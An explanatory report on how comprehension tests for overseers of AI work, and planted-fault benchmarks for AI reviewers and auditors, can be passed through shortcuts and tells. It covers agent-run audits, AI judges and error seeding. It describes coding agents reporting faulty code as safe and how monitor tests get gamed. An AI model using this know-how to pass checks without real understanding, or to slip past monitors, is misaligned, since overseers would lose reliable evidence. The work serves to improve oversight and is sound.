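# How comprehension tests for AI overseers can be passed without understanding

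## What a comprehension test for an AI overseer is, and what counts as gaming it

Many organisations that give work to AI systems have a person, the overseer, who accepts or rejects the result. Often the overseer must approve an AI-prepared verdict, which is a conclusion that an AI has reached and argued for, such as that an applicant is a poor credit risk or that a change to a program is safe to release. A comprehension test is any check meant to show that the overseer understands the verdict and has not simply gone along with it. Some overseers use an AI assistant to help them judge, and the assistant can be given the same kinds of test.

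An engineer at a firm that bills its members might have to check a function written by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs with little supervision. The function should calculate what each member owes by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The agent reports that the change is safe, and the firm's automatic checks pass, but the function ignores refunds. A member with a charge of 40 dollars and a refund of 40 dollars still appears to owe 40. Testing that combination reveals the fault immediately, but rerunning the example supplied with the task does not, and neither does a sensible-looking test of cancelled charges. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this fault in an experiment on how people supervise coding agents.

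European law will soon require that overseers be equipped to understand the systems they watch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The article specifies no test or pass mark. It also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The same regulation softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Technical standards that might supply a test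 or pass mark are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it concerns quality management.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, which might include an item that the overseer has received adequate training. This is cheap, and a tick confirms that the training took place. The other is to have overseers work with the system for a set period and record whether they catch its errors. This costs far more, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. A comprehension test is meant to provide some of the second kind of evidence at closer to the cost of a checklist.

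### Why activity and confidence cannot stand in for a test

How busily overseers check and how sure they are of their judgments are poor substitutes for a comprehension test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must answer one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of separate parts of a program).

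Dissanayake and colleagues measured the problem by having 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault, like the missing refunds, that the checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

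They measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how participants rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioural oversight was what participants visibly did, such as reading the code, reopening the requirements, running extra examples or questioning the agent. Effective oversight was whether participants found and fixed the fault.

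In 65 of the experiment's 71 usable attempts at silent faults, the participant did more than run the compulsory check, but this extra work often failed to expose the fault. Participants examined a risk relevant to the task's requirements in only 40 attempts, and found evidence that exposed the fault in 35 of those. They recognised the fault in 30 of the 35 and misread the evidence in the other five. They fixed 26 of the faults they had recognised and another two without any targeted test, for an overall success rate of 28 in 71, or 39%.

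Confidence was no better a guide. Participants missed 43 silent faults and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of those cases. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, although participants saw their first-round results in between. Detection rates, by contrast, ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat informative. People who felt they had checked more carefully than usual were more likely to have caught the fault, but a manager could not use the ratings to compare two engineers.

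The study comes closer than most to the overseer's real position, since participants had to decide whether to hand over work that an agent had declared finished. But its tasks were short and the researchers had planted the faults, so the 39% depends heavily on which faults they chose. The detection rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The increase may come partly from better checking and partly from knowing what sort of exercise it was, a hint that engineers don't get in their ordinary work. After learning of a first-round failure, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

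### How much an overseer needs to understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep, while working with AI help, to oversee the work and answer for it. Below this threshold, oversight becomes a formality. The threshold has three parts, and strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent prose. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning without the AI's summary when something has gone wrong. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognize when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop.

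In the billing case, an engineer using verification would try a refund before approving. An engineer using reconstruction could work back from a batch of wrong bills to the assumption that produced them. An engineer with boundary awareness might notice that nobody has specified what happens when the firm refunds a charge it later cancels, and would ask someone who can settle it.

Lin and colleagues want people to take the checks unaided, though they do not object to tools in daily work. They want to know whether a person can still reason when AI help is absent, late or in dispute, and a test taken with the assistant switched on cannot show that. The rule could fail an engineer who oversees well with tools that will always be available, but a test that allows the tools leaves it unclear whose understanding was measured. The paper is an argument and reports no experiment. It sets no threshold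 score and leaves the development of an operational standard to later research. Lin and colleagues also warn that the checks become a formality when an employer rewards speed, because people learn to give the least answer that satisfies the prompt.

### Four forms of test

Comprehension tests for overseers take four main forms, which differ in what the examiner asks and in where the right answer comes from.

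| Form | Sample item, for the billing change | How the examiner marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the planted flaw | Here is the function with the agent's favourable report. (The examiner has altered the code so that it ignores refunds.) Would you approve it? If not, which input shows the fault? | The examiner put the flaw in and knows where it is |
| Predict the AI | The agent is about to review a second change, which rounds every charge before adding. Will it call that change safe? | The examiner runs the agent on the second change and compares |
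| Explain the verdict | With the report closed, explain why a cancelled charge leaves the balance alone, and which part of the code ensures this | A grader compares the explanation with a list of points it should contain |
| Answer questions | A member has an approved charge of 40, a refund of 40 and a cancelled charge of 15. What balance should the function return? | A fixed key: zero |

Predicting what the AI will do, which researchers call forward simulation, tests knowledge of the agent, while the other items test knowledge of the billing code. An engineer can have one kind of knowledge without the other. One who knows the firm's billing rules thoroughly may still guess badly about what the agent will approve. Another who has noticed that the agent approves nearly everything may predict "safe" every time and score well without reading any code. An overseer needs both kinds of knowledge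 to judge whether a particular verdict is right and to know when the agent tends to go wrong.

Tests with planted flaws are the most like the overseer's job. Lin and colleagues recommend them for software engineers, who would diagnose injected bugs, and for clinicians, who would review patient charts with inserted errors. Explanations give the overseer the most room to show insight but are the hardest to mark consistently. Question tests are the easiest to run at scale. They range from short quizzes to proposed comprehension audits, which would examine AI researchers on their own projects.

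### Understanding, and passing without it

When the goal is to approve a verdict, it is useful to define understanding by what the overseer can do with new cases. An overseer understands the verdict on the billing function if they can say what the function should do with a partial refund, which change to the requirements would make the verdict wrong, and whether an odd bill points to a fault, even though the agent's report covered none of these. A transfer question tests this directly by requiring the overseer to apply an idea to a case that was in neither the explanation nor the practice material.

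One objection is that understanding means grasping the reasons for something, and that a person can answer correctly without grasping them. But a grasp of reasons that never improved a judgement would be useless to anyone relying on the approval. The definition also applies to both AI assistants and people, and we can use it without first settling what goes on inside either. However, new cases are endless and every test is short, so a way of answering can work on the cases an examiner samples and fail everywhere else.

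Gaming is passing a comprehension test by a route that does not need the understanding the test is meant to measure. The route is a shortcut, such as a cue in the wording, a memorised answer or a rule of thumb like "predict safe every time". Gaming need not be intentional. An engineer who gets hold of the answers beforehand games the test on purpose, but one who remembers from last month's training that the fault involved refunds, tries a refund and finds the fault may sincerely believe that this was understanding. A participant in an experiment like *Looks Fine to Me* may believe the same after asking the agent to recheck its own code and seeing the fault disappear, without ever learning what it was. That attempt would count as effective oversight, because the outcome measure records only whether the participant resolved the fault.

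Passing a test without understanding is equally misleading to anyone reading the scores whether it is deliberate or innocent, but the two call for different remedies. The pilot studies reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) show this. The researchers wanted a quiz that would reveal whether programmers who use an AI assistant learn less about the code they produce. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did despite stricter instructions, and people used AI on the quiz as well as on the programming. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens, and confirmed that the cheating had stopped.

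The recordings then showed participants scrolling back and forth between questions, because code in one question gave away the answer to another. No rule forbade this, and it is hard to say whether it was cheating or sensible test-taking. Surveillance would not have fixed the problem, because the flaw was in the quiz. Shen and Tamkin split the questions across several pages so that no page contained hints to its own questions, and participants scrolled less.

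### A quiz that detected lost understanding

The quiz worked after those repairs. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete correct code on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. Some questions tested concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails with an unhandled error. For others, participants had to read code and work out the order in which tasks would start and finish, or find a bug.

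The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 points is about 15%. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the fellowship behind the study, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to an overseer's work.

A manager looking only at the completed programs would have preferred the AI group, because everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 participants without AI ran out of time. Only the quiz showed what the AI group had failed to learn. Scores within that group also varied with how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, against 39% for the four who had it write everything, although groups that small can only suggest a pattern.

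The experiment's conditions favoured an honest result because participants received a flat $150 regardless of score, the library was new to all of them, and the researchers had already found and closed two shortcuts. None of these conditions holds when a person's job depends on passing and colleagues have already taken the same test. The participants were also learners writing code, not overseers approving an AI's conclusion, and they took the quiz minutes after the task. Nobody checked whether high scorers would later catch more faults in an agent's work. The experiment does show that a short, unaided quiz can detect a loss of understanding that isn't visible in the finished work.

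### How much a pass is worth

Gaming makes a pass weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 overseers, half of whom understand the verdicts they approve, and 95% of those who understand pass. That gives 475 deserved passes. If 10% of the other 500 also pass, there are 50 undeserved passes, and the chance that someone who passed understands is 475 out of 525, or about 90%. If shortcuts let 60% of the other 500 pass, there are 300 undeserved passes, and the chance falls to 475 out of 775, or about 61%. The chance was 50% before the test, so the employer has learned very little.

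Let u be the share of overseers who understand, s the pass rate among them, and g the pass rate among the rest. The chance that someone who passed understands is us / (us + (1 − u)g). Gaming raises g, which lowers this chance, and the harm is worst where understanding is rare. If only a fifth of overseers understand, one who passes has a 70% chance of understanding when g is 10%, and a 28% chance when g is 60%.

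Failing the test remains strong evidence that someone doesn't understand, even as g rises. In the original example with g at 60%, only 25 of the 225 people who fail are people who understand. An employer can therefore still use a gamed test to identify some of the people who are unfit, long after a pass has stopped showing that someone is fit. But the employer can't tell from the pass rate that the test is being gamed. The pass rate rises from 52.5% to 77.5% as g rises from 10% to 60%, and it would rise just as much if g stayed at 10% and good training raised the share who understand from 50% to 79%.

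To tell these apart, an examiner needs an estimate of g, and usually gets one by giving the test to people or programs without access to the material it covers. Their score is the shortcut baseline. If engineers who have never seen the billing function pass a test on it, the test can be gamed. A low baseline is weaker evidence that the test can't be gamed, because it rules out only the shortcuts those test-takers tried. Shen and Tamkin had no group that took the quiz without first doing the Trio tasks, so we can't tell how much of the AI group's 50% reflects learning about Trio and how much an experienced Python programmer could have guessed.

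## Bugs planted in code compared with bugs that occur naturally

Examiners plant bugs so that they can calculate what share of them a reviewer catches. They can't do this with a program's naturally occurring bugs, because nobody has a complete list of those. But the result is useful only if reviewers catch real bugs about as often as planted ones.

Software testers make the same assumption when they use error seeding, a method of estimating how many real bugs a program contains:

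total real bugs = real bugs found × bugs planted ÷ planted bugs found

Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 planted bugs, or 90%, and also find 9 real ones. These results don't show how many real bugs are left, because that depends on how often the reviewers catch real bugs. If they also caught 90% of the real bugs, the program had 10 and one is left. If they catch real bugs only half as often as planted ones, the 9 they found are 45% of the total, so the program had 20 and 11 are left.

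The estimate can also go wrong by chance. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 planted bugs could have a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%, which puts the estimated total of real bugs between 9 and 13 even if real and planted bugs are equally hard to find. Planting more bugs narrows that range but doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty. To correct for it, an examiner has to divide the estimate by r, the catch rate for real bugs divided by the catch rate for planted ones. The ordinary formula uses r = 1. Measuring r requires a set of real bugs identified independently of the reviewers. Two studies from late 2026 have such sets, but their reviewers are AI systems, not people.

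### Real and planted bugs in the same chip designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds of bug by having twelve AI models review small hardware designs. The designs were modules of 6 to 134 lines in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A model saw a written specification and one module, and had to label the module correct or buggy without running a simulation.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a version with a real bug and a version with a planted one. The real bugs came from language models' failed attempts to write the module. The planted bugs were mutants, which are copies of the correct module with one small change, such as a reversed equality test. In simulation, every correct version passed its tests and every buggy version failed.

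With twelve models and 42 designs, there were 504 chances to miss each kind of bug. The models missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 planted ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a planted bug changes a single visible token, while a real bug, written by a language model, sits inside code that the model produced to look right. The study did not test this explanation.

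The reviewers caught 94.4% of real bugs and 98.2% of planted ones, so r is about 0.96 and an error-seeding estimate of the total would be only 4% too low. But an overseer's employer cares about the bugs that get through, and the estimate of those would be much less accurate. Out of 1,000 real bugs, these reviewers would miss about 56, while the seeding formula would predict 17.

The scores of individual models show the same problem. Six of the twelve models caught all 42 planted bugs but missed 11 real bugs between them. The planted bugs exposed the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which missed four of them and nine real ones, but they were little help in ranking the others. These figures come from only 42 designs, so a few hard bugs could account for many of the misses.

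The type of planted bug also mattered. In a slightly larger set of 50 planted bugs, the models missed swapped branches of a conditional 6 times in 120, close to their miss rate for real bugs. They never missed a swapped logical operator in 132 attempts. An examiner could therefore widen or narrow the gap in miss rates between real and planted bugs by choosing which types to plant.

A reviewer can also get a high catch rate by rejecting most modules, correct or not. On Mahmud's main set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of the bugs but also rejected 59% of the correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected under 2% of the correct modules. A test made up only of buggy modules would rank GPT-4.1 higher. Adding correct modules makes it possible to penalize false rejections.

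A reviewer may correctly reject a module without knowing what is wrong with it. Mahmud had other AI models audit the reasons given for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts on the main set, and a person checked the reasons that the auditors labelled false. Overall, the models cited the real defect in 94% of these verdicts. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset but objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the reset, so an examiner who marked only the verdict would have given both models credit.

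Tests that use natural bugs are harder to grade than tests that use planted ones, because someone first has to establish that the natural bugs are bugs. Mahmud began with 120 designs and found that six of the supposed bugs were harmless. Those modules did the same thing as the correct versions and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. The six accounted for 59 of the 118 recorded misses, so half of the reviewers' apparent failures were errors in the answer key.

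### Planted errors in answers from a database

The gap was much wider in a study of database questions. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a system that their own company develops. A language model turns a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and writes up the result. A second layer, which acts as an automated overseer, scores the answer and decides whether to show it, show it with a warning or withhold it. Some of its checks apply fixed rules, such as that every table in the query must exist. Others use an AI judge to look for problems such as an unanswered part of the question.

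Venkat and Anjali took answers labelled correct and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each, for a total of 480. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new rows, so that the text agreed with the faulty result. The system withheld all 240 answers with errors that the fixed rules were designed to catch. It did less well on the four kinds that depended on the judge:

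| Planted error | Withheld after planting | Intended check fired | Same answers withheld before planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year or date shifted by one year | 90% | 83% | 42% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75% | 97% | 38% |
| Sort order or comparison reversed | 75% | 63% | 33% |
| Half the rows or a column left out | 70% | 55% | 33% |

The last column overstates how well the system detected the planted errors, because it was already withholding a third or more of these answers when nothing was wrong with them. Of the answers it had previously let through, it withheld between 70% and 91% once they contained one of the four judge-dependent errors. For the last two kinds of error, the system also withheld more answers than the intended check had flagged, so some of the catches came from other checks.

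The system did far worse on the model's own mistakes than on planted ones. Across all eight kinds of error, planting raised the share of answers withheld from 37% to 89%. Among answers without planted errors, the system withheld 43.7% of the 410 wrong ones and 35.7% of the correct ones, a difference of only eight points. The comparison is not exact, because the 43.7% reflects the whole scoring system and not the judge's checks alone. The result is still close to the worked example, in which reviewers caught real bugs half as often as planted ones.

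Part of the reason is that Venkat and Anjali took the planted errors from the list of failures that the checks were designed to catch, while the model's real mistakes tended to be of other kinds. It rarely invented a table. More often, in their account, a model picks the wrong column or definition and then calculates correctly. In their example, the question is how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. Every table exists and every number matches a returned row, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago.

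The exact percentages are uncertain, because an AI model decided which answers were wrong. When the researchers rebuilt and reran that labelling step, the labels on 114 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 changed from right to wrong. But the pattern recurred on a second set of questions, where the system withheld 54.8% of wrong answers and 49.0% of correct ones. Venkat and Anjali conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well systems detect real ones, a result unfavourable to their own company's product.

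### Evidence from people

There is less evidence on people, and it is mixed. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words and an AI model wrote the code, which the course platform ran against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student had a natural bug to deal with. If it passed, the platform had the model insert a small bug and gave the student the broken version.

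When the first code a student received contained a planted bug, the student's next move succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a natural bug. The planted bugs were small, such as a counter that goes up by two instead of one. Students who edited the code typically changed 4 characters to fix a planted bug and 24 to fix a natural one.

Pădurean and colleagues warn against using these results to compare the difficulty of planted and natural bugs. A student received a planted bug only after writing a description good enough to produce correct code, so natural bugs went more often to students who had misdescribed the task or were working on a harder one. The students also knew from failed tests that the code they had to repair was broken, whereas an overseer first has to notice that something is wrong.

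An older study found the opposite. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's work training "critic" models to help people review code written by ChatGPT. The study used two sets of bugs. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to make the first set, and the researchers collected the second from bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a person had noticed during ordinary rating work. Programmers with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, spending around 50 minutes on each example. Their reviews were less likely to cover all the serious problems when the bugs had been inserted.

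Both sets of bugs were selected in ways that favour this result. The programmers who inserted bugs had access to an AI critic and were asked to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught. The study therefore doesn't show whether planted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. An employer that builds a test from past mistakes faces the same limitation, because its records contain only the mistakes that somebody caught. Mahmud avoided this limitation by using simulation to identify real bugs, and Venkat and Anjali avoided it by comparing answers with a reference.

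OpenAI's critic also became better at finding the kind of bug it was trained on. Most of its training data contained inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. In a separate experiment, people had to choose between a working and a failing solution to a difficult programming problem. The failing solutions contained a model's own mistakes rather than inserted bugs, and an early critic did not significantly help people tell the two solutions apart.

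These results rule out a standard correction for scores on planted bugs. The value of r can be above or below 1, depending on who planted the bugs, what they were trying to achieve and how the comparison set of real bugs was assembled.

### Easy bugs and tells

A planted bug can be easier to find than a real one even if it has no tell, which is a feature that marks it as planted. Suppose an examiner deletes the line that handles refunds in a billing function. An engineer may notice this quickly, but only by knowing that refunds belong in the calculation. If the examiner's editing program also changes the indentation of every line it touches, an engineer who spots that pattern can find the bug without knowing anything about billing.

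In the first case, the engineer's score is too high but still reflects some understanding, and an examiner who has measured r can adjust it. In the second case, no adjustment helps, because the engineer could score 100% on planted bugs by spotting altered indentation and still find no real bugs, which don't have it. Mahmud's mutants seem to fit the first case, although the study did not check them for tells. Tells are the main concern with CatchBench, a benchmark covered in the next section.

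AI models asked to plant errors can leave obvious clues. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, prompted language models to insert mistakes into worked solutions. The output often included a statement that a mistake was being made, or the mistake looked unnatural. Collections of real bugs can contain clues too. Mahmud discarded eight items from one source because a hint in the specification or a comment in the code revealed the answer.

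One way to look for signs that a bug was planted is to train a classifier to separate altered code from unaltered code. McAleese and colleagues did this and found that small models struggled while larger ones did better. The small models' difficulty rules out the most obvious signs. The larger models' results are harder to interpret, because those models might have picked up subtler signs or understood the code well enough to see the bug.

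The researchers also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Their critic still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these, so it was probably not depending on whatever the classifier had learned to look for. Hiding the specification would be a more direct check. If a reviewer who doesn't know what the code is supposed to do can still identify the altered version, the bug either has superficial features that give it away or is so crude that it hardly tests understanding.

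### Making planted bugs more realistic

Planted bugs should resemble natural ones more closely if they are planted realistically. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in working machine-learning projects made up of many files. The agent explored each project and made plausible changes wherever they fitted, without a fixed list of bug types. Automatic checks kept a set of changes only if it crashed the program or clearly worsened its results. Other AI agents then tried to find and repair the bugs.

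An AI judge rated nearly half of the bugs at 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism. A human expert looked at 30 and found 27 plausible for a working codebase. The agents were least likely to repair the bugs rated most realistic. Many of these were poor modelling choices that broke no rule of the programming language, such as discarding too many of the negative examples in the training data. If real bugs resemble them, a test built from cruder bugs will make reviewers look better than they are.

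Bugs that left a project's own validation score intact were also harder to repair than visible ones. In one case, labels shifted by one position left the validation score at 0.953, while the score on the official test data fell to 0.017. An overseer who relied on the validation score would have approved the project.

The audit is a limited check on realism because it assessed whether each bug could plausibly occur, but did not compare the bugs with a sample of natural ones from similar projects. Even if every bug is plausible, the set could contain too many dramatic failures and too few small ones. The requirement for a clear drop in results makes this imbalance more likely. The planting agent also added comments to justify its changes. These make the edits look like ordinary engineering, but they could reveal the bugs if altered lines carry more justification than the lines around them.

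Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried to reproduce a model's own errors in order to teach models to notice and correct their mistakes. They worked with three small language models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps, each with a wrong step, a statement that it was a mistake, and the right step. They designed the wrong steps by studying the errors such models make, like forgetting to carry a digit.

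For multiplication, the error generator was tested on how well it imitated natural errors, using 100 solutions from each model that contained one. The generator was run 10,000 times at the point where the model had gone wrong, and it reproduced the exact error at least once in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

The training still carried over poorly to natural errors. Google's Gemma model recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones, although the generator had reproduced 99% of its natural errors. Alibaba's Qwen model dropped less on multiplication, from 100% to 78%, but on Sudoku it fell from 94% to 8%. The researchers did not report the same check on the generator for Sudoku, so the multiplication results are stronger evidence that close imitation is not enough. Every model's accuracy on multiplication improved by less than five percentage points.

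The researchers' explanation is that natural errors depend on context. Their generator put errors at random points in a solution, whereas a model goes wrong where the context makes the wrong step look correct. Even after writing that it had made a mistake, Qwen sometimes repeated the wrong step. A planted error can therefore match a natural one digit for digit and still be easier to recognise, because it replaces a step the model had calculated correctly.

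This experiment concerned training, tiny models, and errors in a model's own work, so it provides little direct evidence about people who review someone else's. It applies most closely to an AI assistant built on the same model as the agent it checks. That assistant might easily find a realistic bug planted in a random place, but the agent's own mistakes would tend to occur where the assistant is inclined to make them too.

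## Planted faults that carry a mark of their making

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the way they built the data for *CatchBench* had left tells in it. CatchBench tests methods of auditing AI agents, which check either the permissions an agent holds before it starts or the record of what it did. It scores programs and AI models rather than people, so it is better evidence of how tells arise than of how often people exploit them. The closest case involving people is airport baggage screening.

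### A dependency that never occurs in clean records

The record of an agent's run is a list of steps, such as reading or editing a file. An auditor also needs to know which earlier step each step relied on. Zhao and colleagues took 188 runs in which a coding agent had solved its task and inferred these dependencies with one rule: a step that touches a file depends on the most recent earlier step that touched the same file.

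Suppose an agent reads a billing file at step 1, edits it at step 2 and edits it again at step 3. Under the rule, step 3 depends on step 2. The researchers planted one fault in each run by altering a dependency like this one. In 82 runs they redirected it to an older step, as if step 3 had used the outdated version of the file from step 1. In the other 106 they deleted it, as if step 3 had relied on nothing. They kept each original run for comparison. The right answer was the step they had altered, so nobody had to judge where the fault was.

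Every clean record obeys the rule, because the rule generated its dependencies, and both alterations break the rule. A detector can therefore flag any step that touches a previously used file without depending on the latest step to touch it. The researchers built this detector, which contains nothing about why working from an out-of-date file is dangerous. It picked out the altered step in all 188 faulty runs and flagged none of the 188 clean ones. The result was the same each time they repeated the planting, five times in all.

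General-purpose methods did far worse on some of the same faults. Where the researchers had deleted a dependency, the best general method picked the right step in about 7% of runs, compared with 3.5% for a random guess. A perfect score on this test could come from a very good understanding of how agents fail or from knowing one fact about how the data was made.

The choice of steps to alter left a weaker clue. The planting program could alter only steps that had a dependency, so a rule that picked any such step found 17% of the redirected ones, compared with 3% by chance. The researchers therefore also scored methods on only the steps that the program could have altered, about seven per run, and the rule then did no better than chance on redirected dependencies. This correction did not remove the broken regularity, which was still present among those seven steps.

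To remove that mark, they had to plant faults differently. They took 660 records of agents serving airline and retail customers and replaced a value, such as an identifier that the agent passes to a tool, with a similar-looking value that came from another run and appeared nowhere in the run they were altering. Then they recomputed all the dependencies from the values, so that the faulty record followed the same rule as a clean one. They found 2,077 places to plant this kind of fault. They found only 16 places, in six runs, to plant an out-of-date value, which is too few for a test.

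### An answer key in the order of a list

Another part of CatchBench tests whether a method can spot capabilities that an agent has but doesn't need. It contains 1,187 descriptions of agents from six sources. One source, InjecAgent, supplied 340 lists that combine the tool needed for a user's request with tools an attacker would want. The program that compiled the lists always put the user's tool first.

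In InjecAgent, a rule that keeps the first item and flags the rest therefore found all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms, without using the tools' names or what they can do. Its F1 score, which combines the share of excess capabilities found with the share of flags that are right, was 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same rule scored 0.446 and 0.106 on two other sources, so the order of the items revealed the answer only in InjecAgent. A single average over all six sources would have hidden this difference.

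An AI judge scored 0.990 on InjecAgent but between 0.362 and 0.744 on the three sources whose answer keys came from other AI models. The 0.990 can't serve as evidence of understanding, because a rule that requires no understanding scored higher. These scores don't prove that the judge used the order of the list.

Shuffling the lists would remove the clue but may not be enough. In one source, the researchers added the excess capabilities themselves and shuffled the lists, yet simple word-matching rules could still pick out many of the additions.

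### Five tests for admitting planted faults as evidence

Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that a collection of planted faults must meet before scores on it count as evidence. They applied these conditions to the file-based faults, which were made by editing dependencies, and to the value-based faults that replaced the file-based ones.

| Admissibility test | File-based faults | Value-based faults |
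|---|---|---|
| The fault matches a documented way in which agents fail | Passed | Undetermined |
| A method that knows only how the faults were made can't easily find them | Failed | Undetermined |
| Faulty and clean runs look alike overall | Undetermined, because the researchers set no threshold | Undetermined |
| The answer key doesn't depend on any detector | Passed | Passed |
| People confirm that the faults are real, in data without guessed dependencies | Not met | Not met |

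Neither collection passed, so the researchers drew no conclusions from either about which methods audit well. They published the scores on the file-based faults only to show which alterations each method responds to, and they left the value-based faults out of the benchmark's results.

The researchers could have been more lenient with the value-based faults. They had tried six rules for detecting traces of the planting, such as an odd format or a typical position, and all six scored within five percentage points of chance. But that is reassuring only if the rules would have detected traces that were there, so the researchers added obvious ones as a check. Three of the rules detected them, scoring between 38 and 53 points above chance. The researchers hadn't run this check on the other three, one of which had come closest to the five-point limit. They had also adjusted the planting program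 after seeing earlier results from the same kind of check, which made good results more likely.

None of the five tests compares miss rates for planted and natural faults, so a collection could pass them all and still have the gap that Mahmud found in chip designs.

### How to compute a shortcut baseline

An examiner can compute a shortcut baseline for any planted-flaw test before an overseer takes it. The examiner first lists every step of the planting procedure, then turns each into a rule that ignores the subject of the test. For example, one rule might flag changed formatting if a program made the edits, and another might flag certain places if the flaws could go only there.

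The next step is to score every rule on the items that overseers will see, clean ones included, with the same marking scheme. The list should include the laziest rule of all, which is to flag everything. If a share p of the items are flawed, this rule finds all of them and is right in a share p of its flags, so

F1 of flagging everything = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In InjecAgent, 60% of the listed capabilities were excess, so flagging everything scores 0.75. In another CatchBench source, where 40% were excess, flagging everything scores 0.574. The best method the researchers tested got the same score on that source, so the score doesn't show whether the method could tell excess capabilities from the rest.

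The baseline is the score of the best rule, which may not be the most obvious rule. On the CrewAI source, flagging everything scored 0.388 and the best method scored 0.518, an apparent margin of 0.130. But the keep-the-first-item rule scored 0.446, which cuts the margin to 0.072. An examiner who tries many rules should choose the best on one half of the items and score it on the other half, because the top rule may have done well by chance.

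The examiner must also check the scoring. An early version of CatchBench's scoring program for value-based faults removed the altered step from the list of candidates, so every method scored zero. The researchers noticed the error because they had included a method that was bound to find the fault if the scoring worked.

Suppose a billing test has 100 code changes, 50 of them flawed, and the examiner's editing program has altered the indentation in 45 of the flawed changes. Two of the correct changes also have altered indentation. A rule that rejects any change with altered indentation is right about 45 flawed changes and 48 correct ones, for a score of 93%. If the pass mark is 80%, anyone who notices the indentation can pass.

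A baseline of 93% doesn't show that a particular engineer who scored 95% took the shortcut. The five flawed changes with normal indentation are more informative, because an engineer who catches them has used something other than indentation. Five is too few to rely on, so the examiner should produce more or fix the editing program.

Another way to look for a shortcut is to remove a suspected clue and see whether scores fall. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, planted faults in data pipelines and had AI agents name the component responsible. They counted a correct answer as unsupported if the agent had inspected less than half of the evidence linking the symptom to its cause. Among correct answers, 75 of 326 were unsupported when the fault produced an explicit error, compared with none of 105 when it silently produced a wrong figure.

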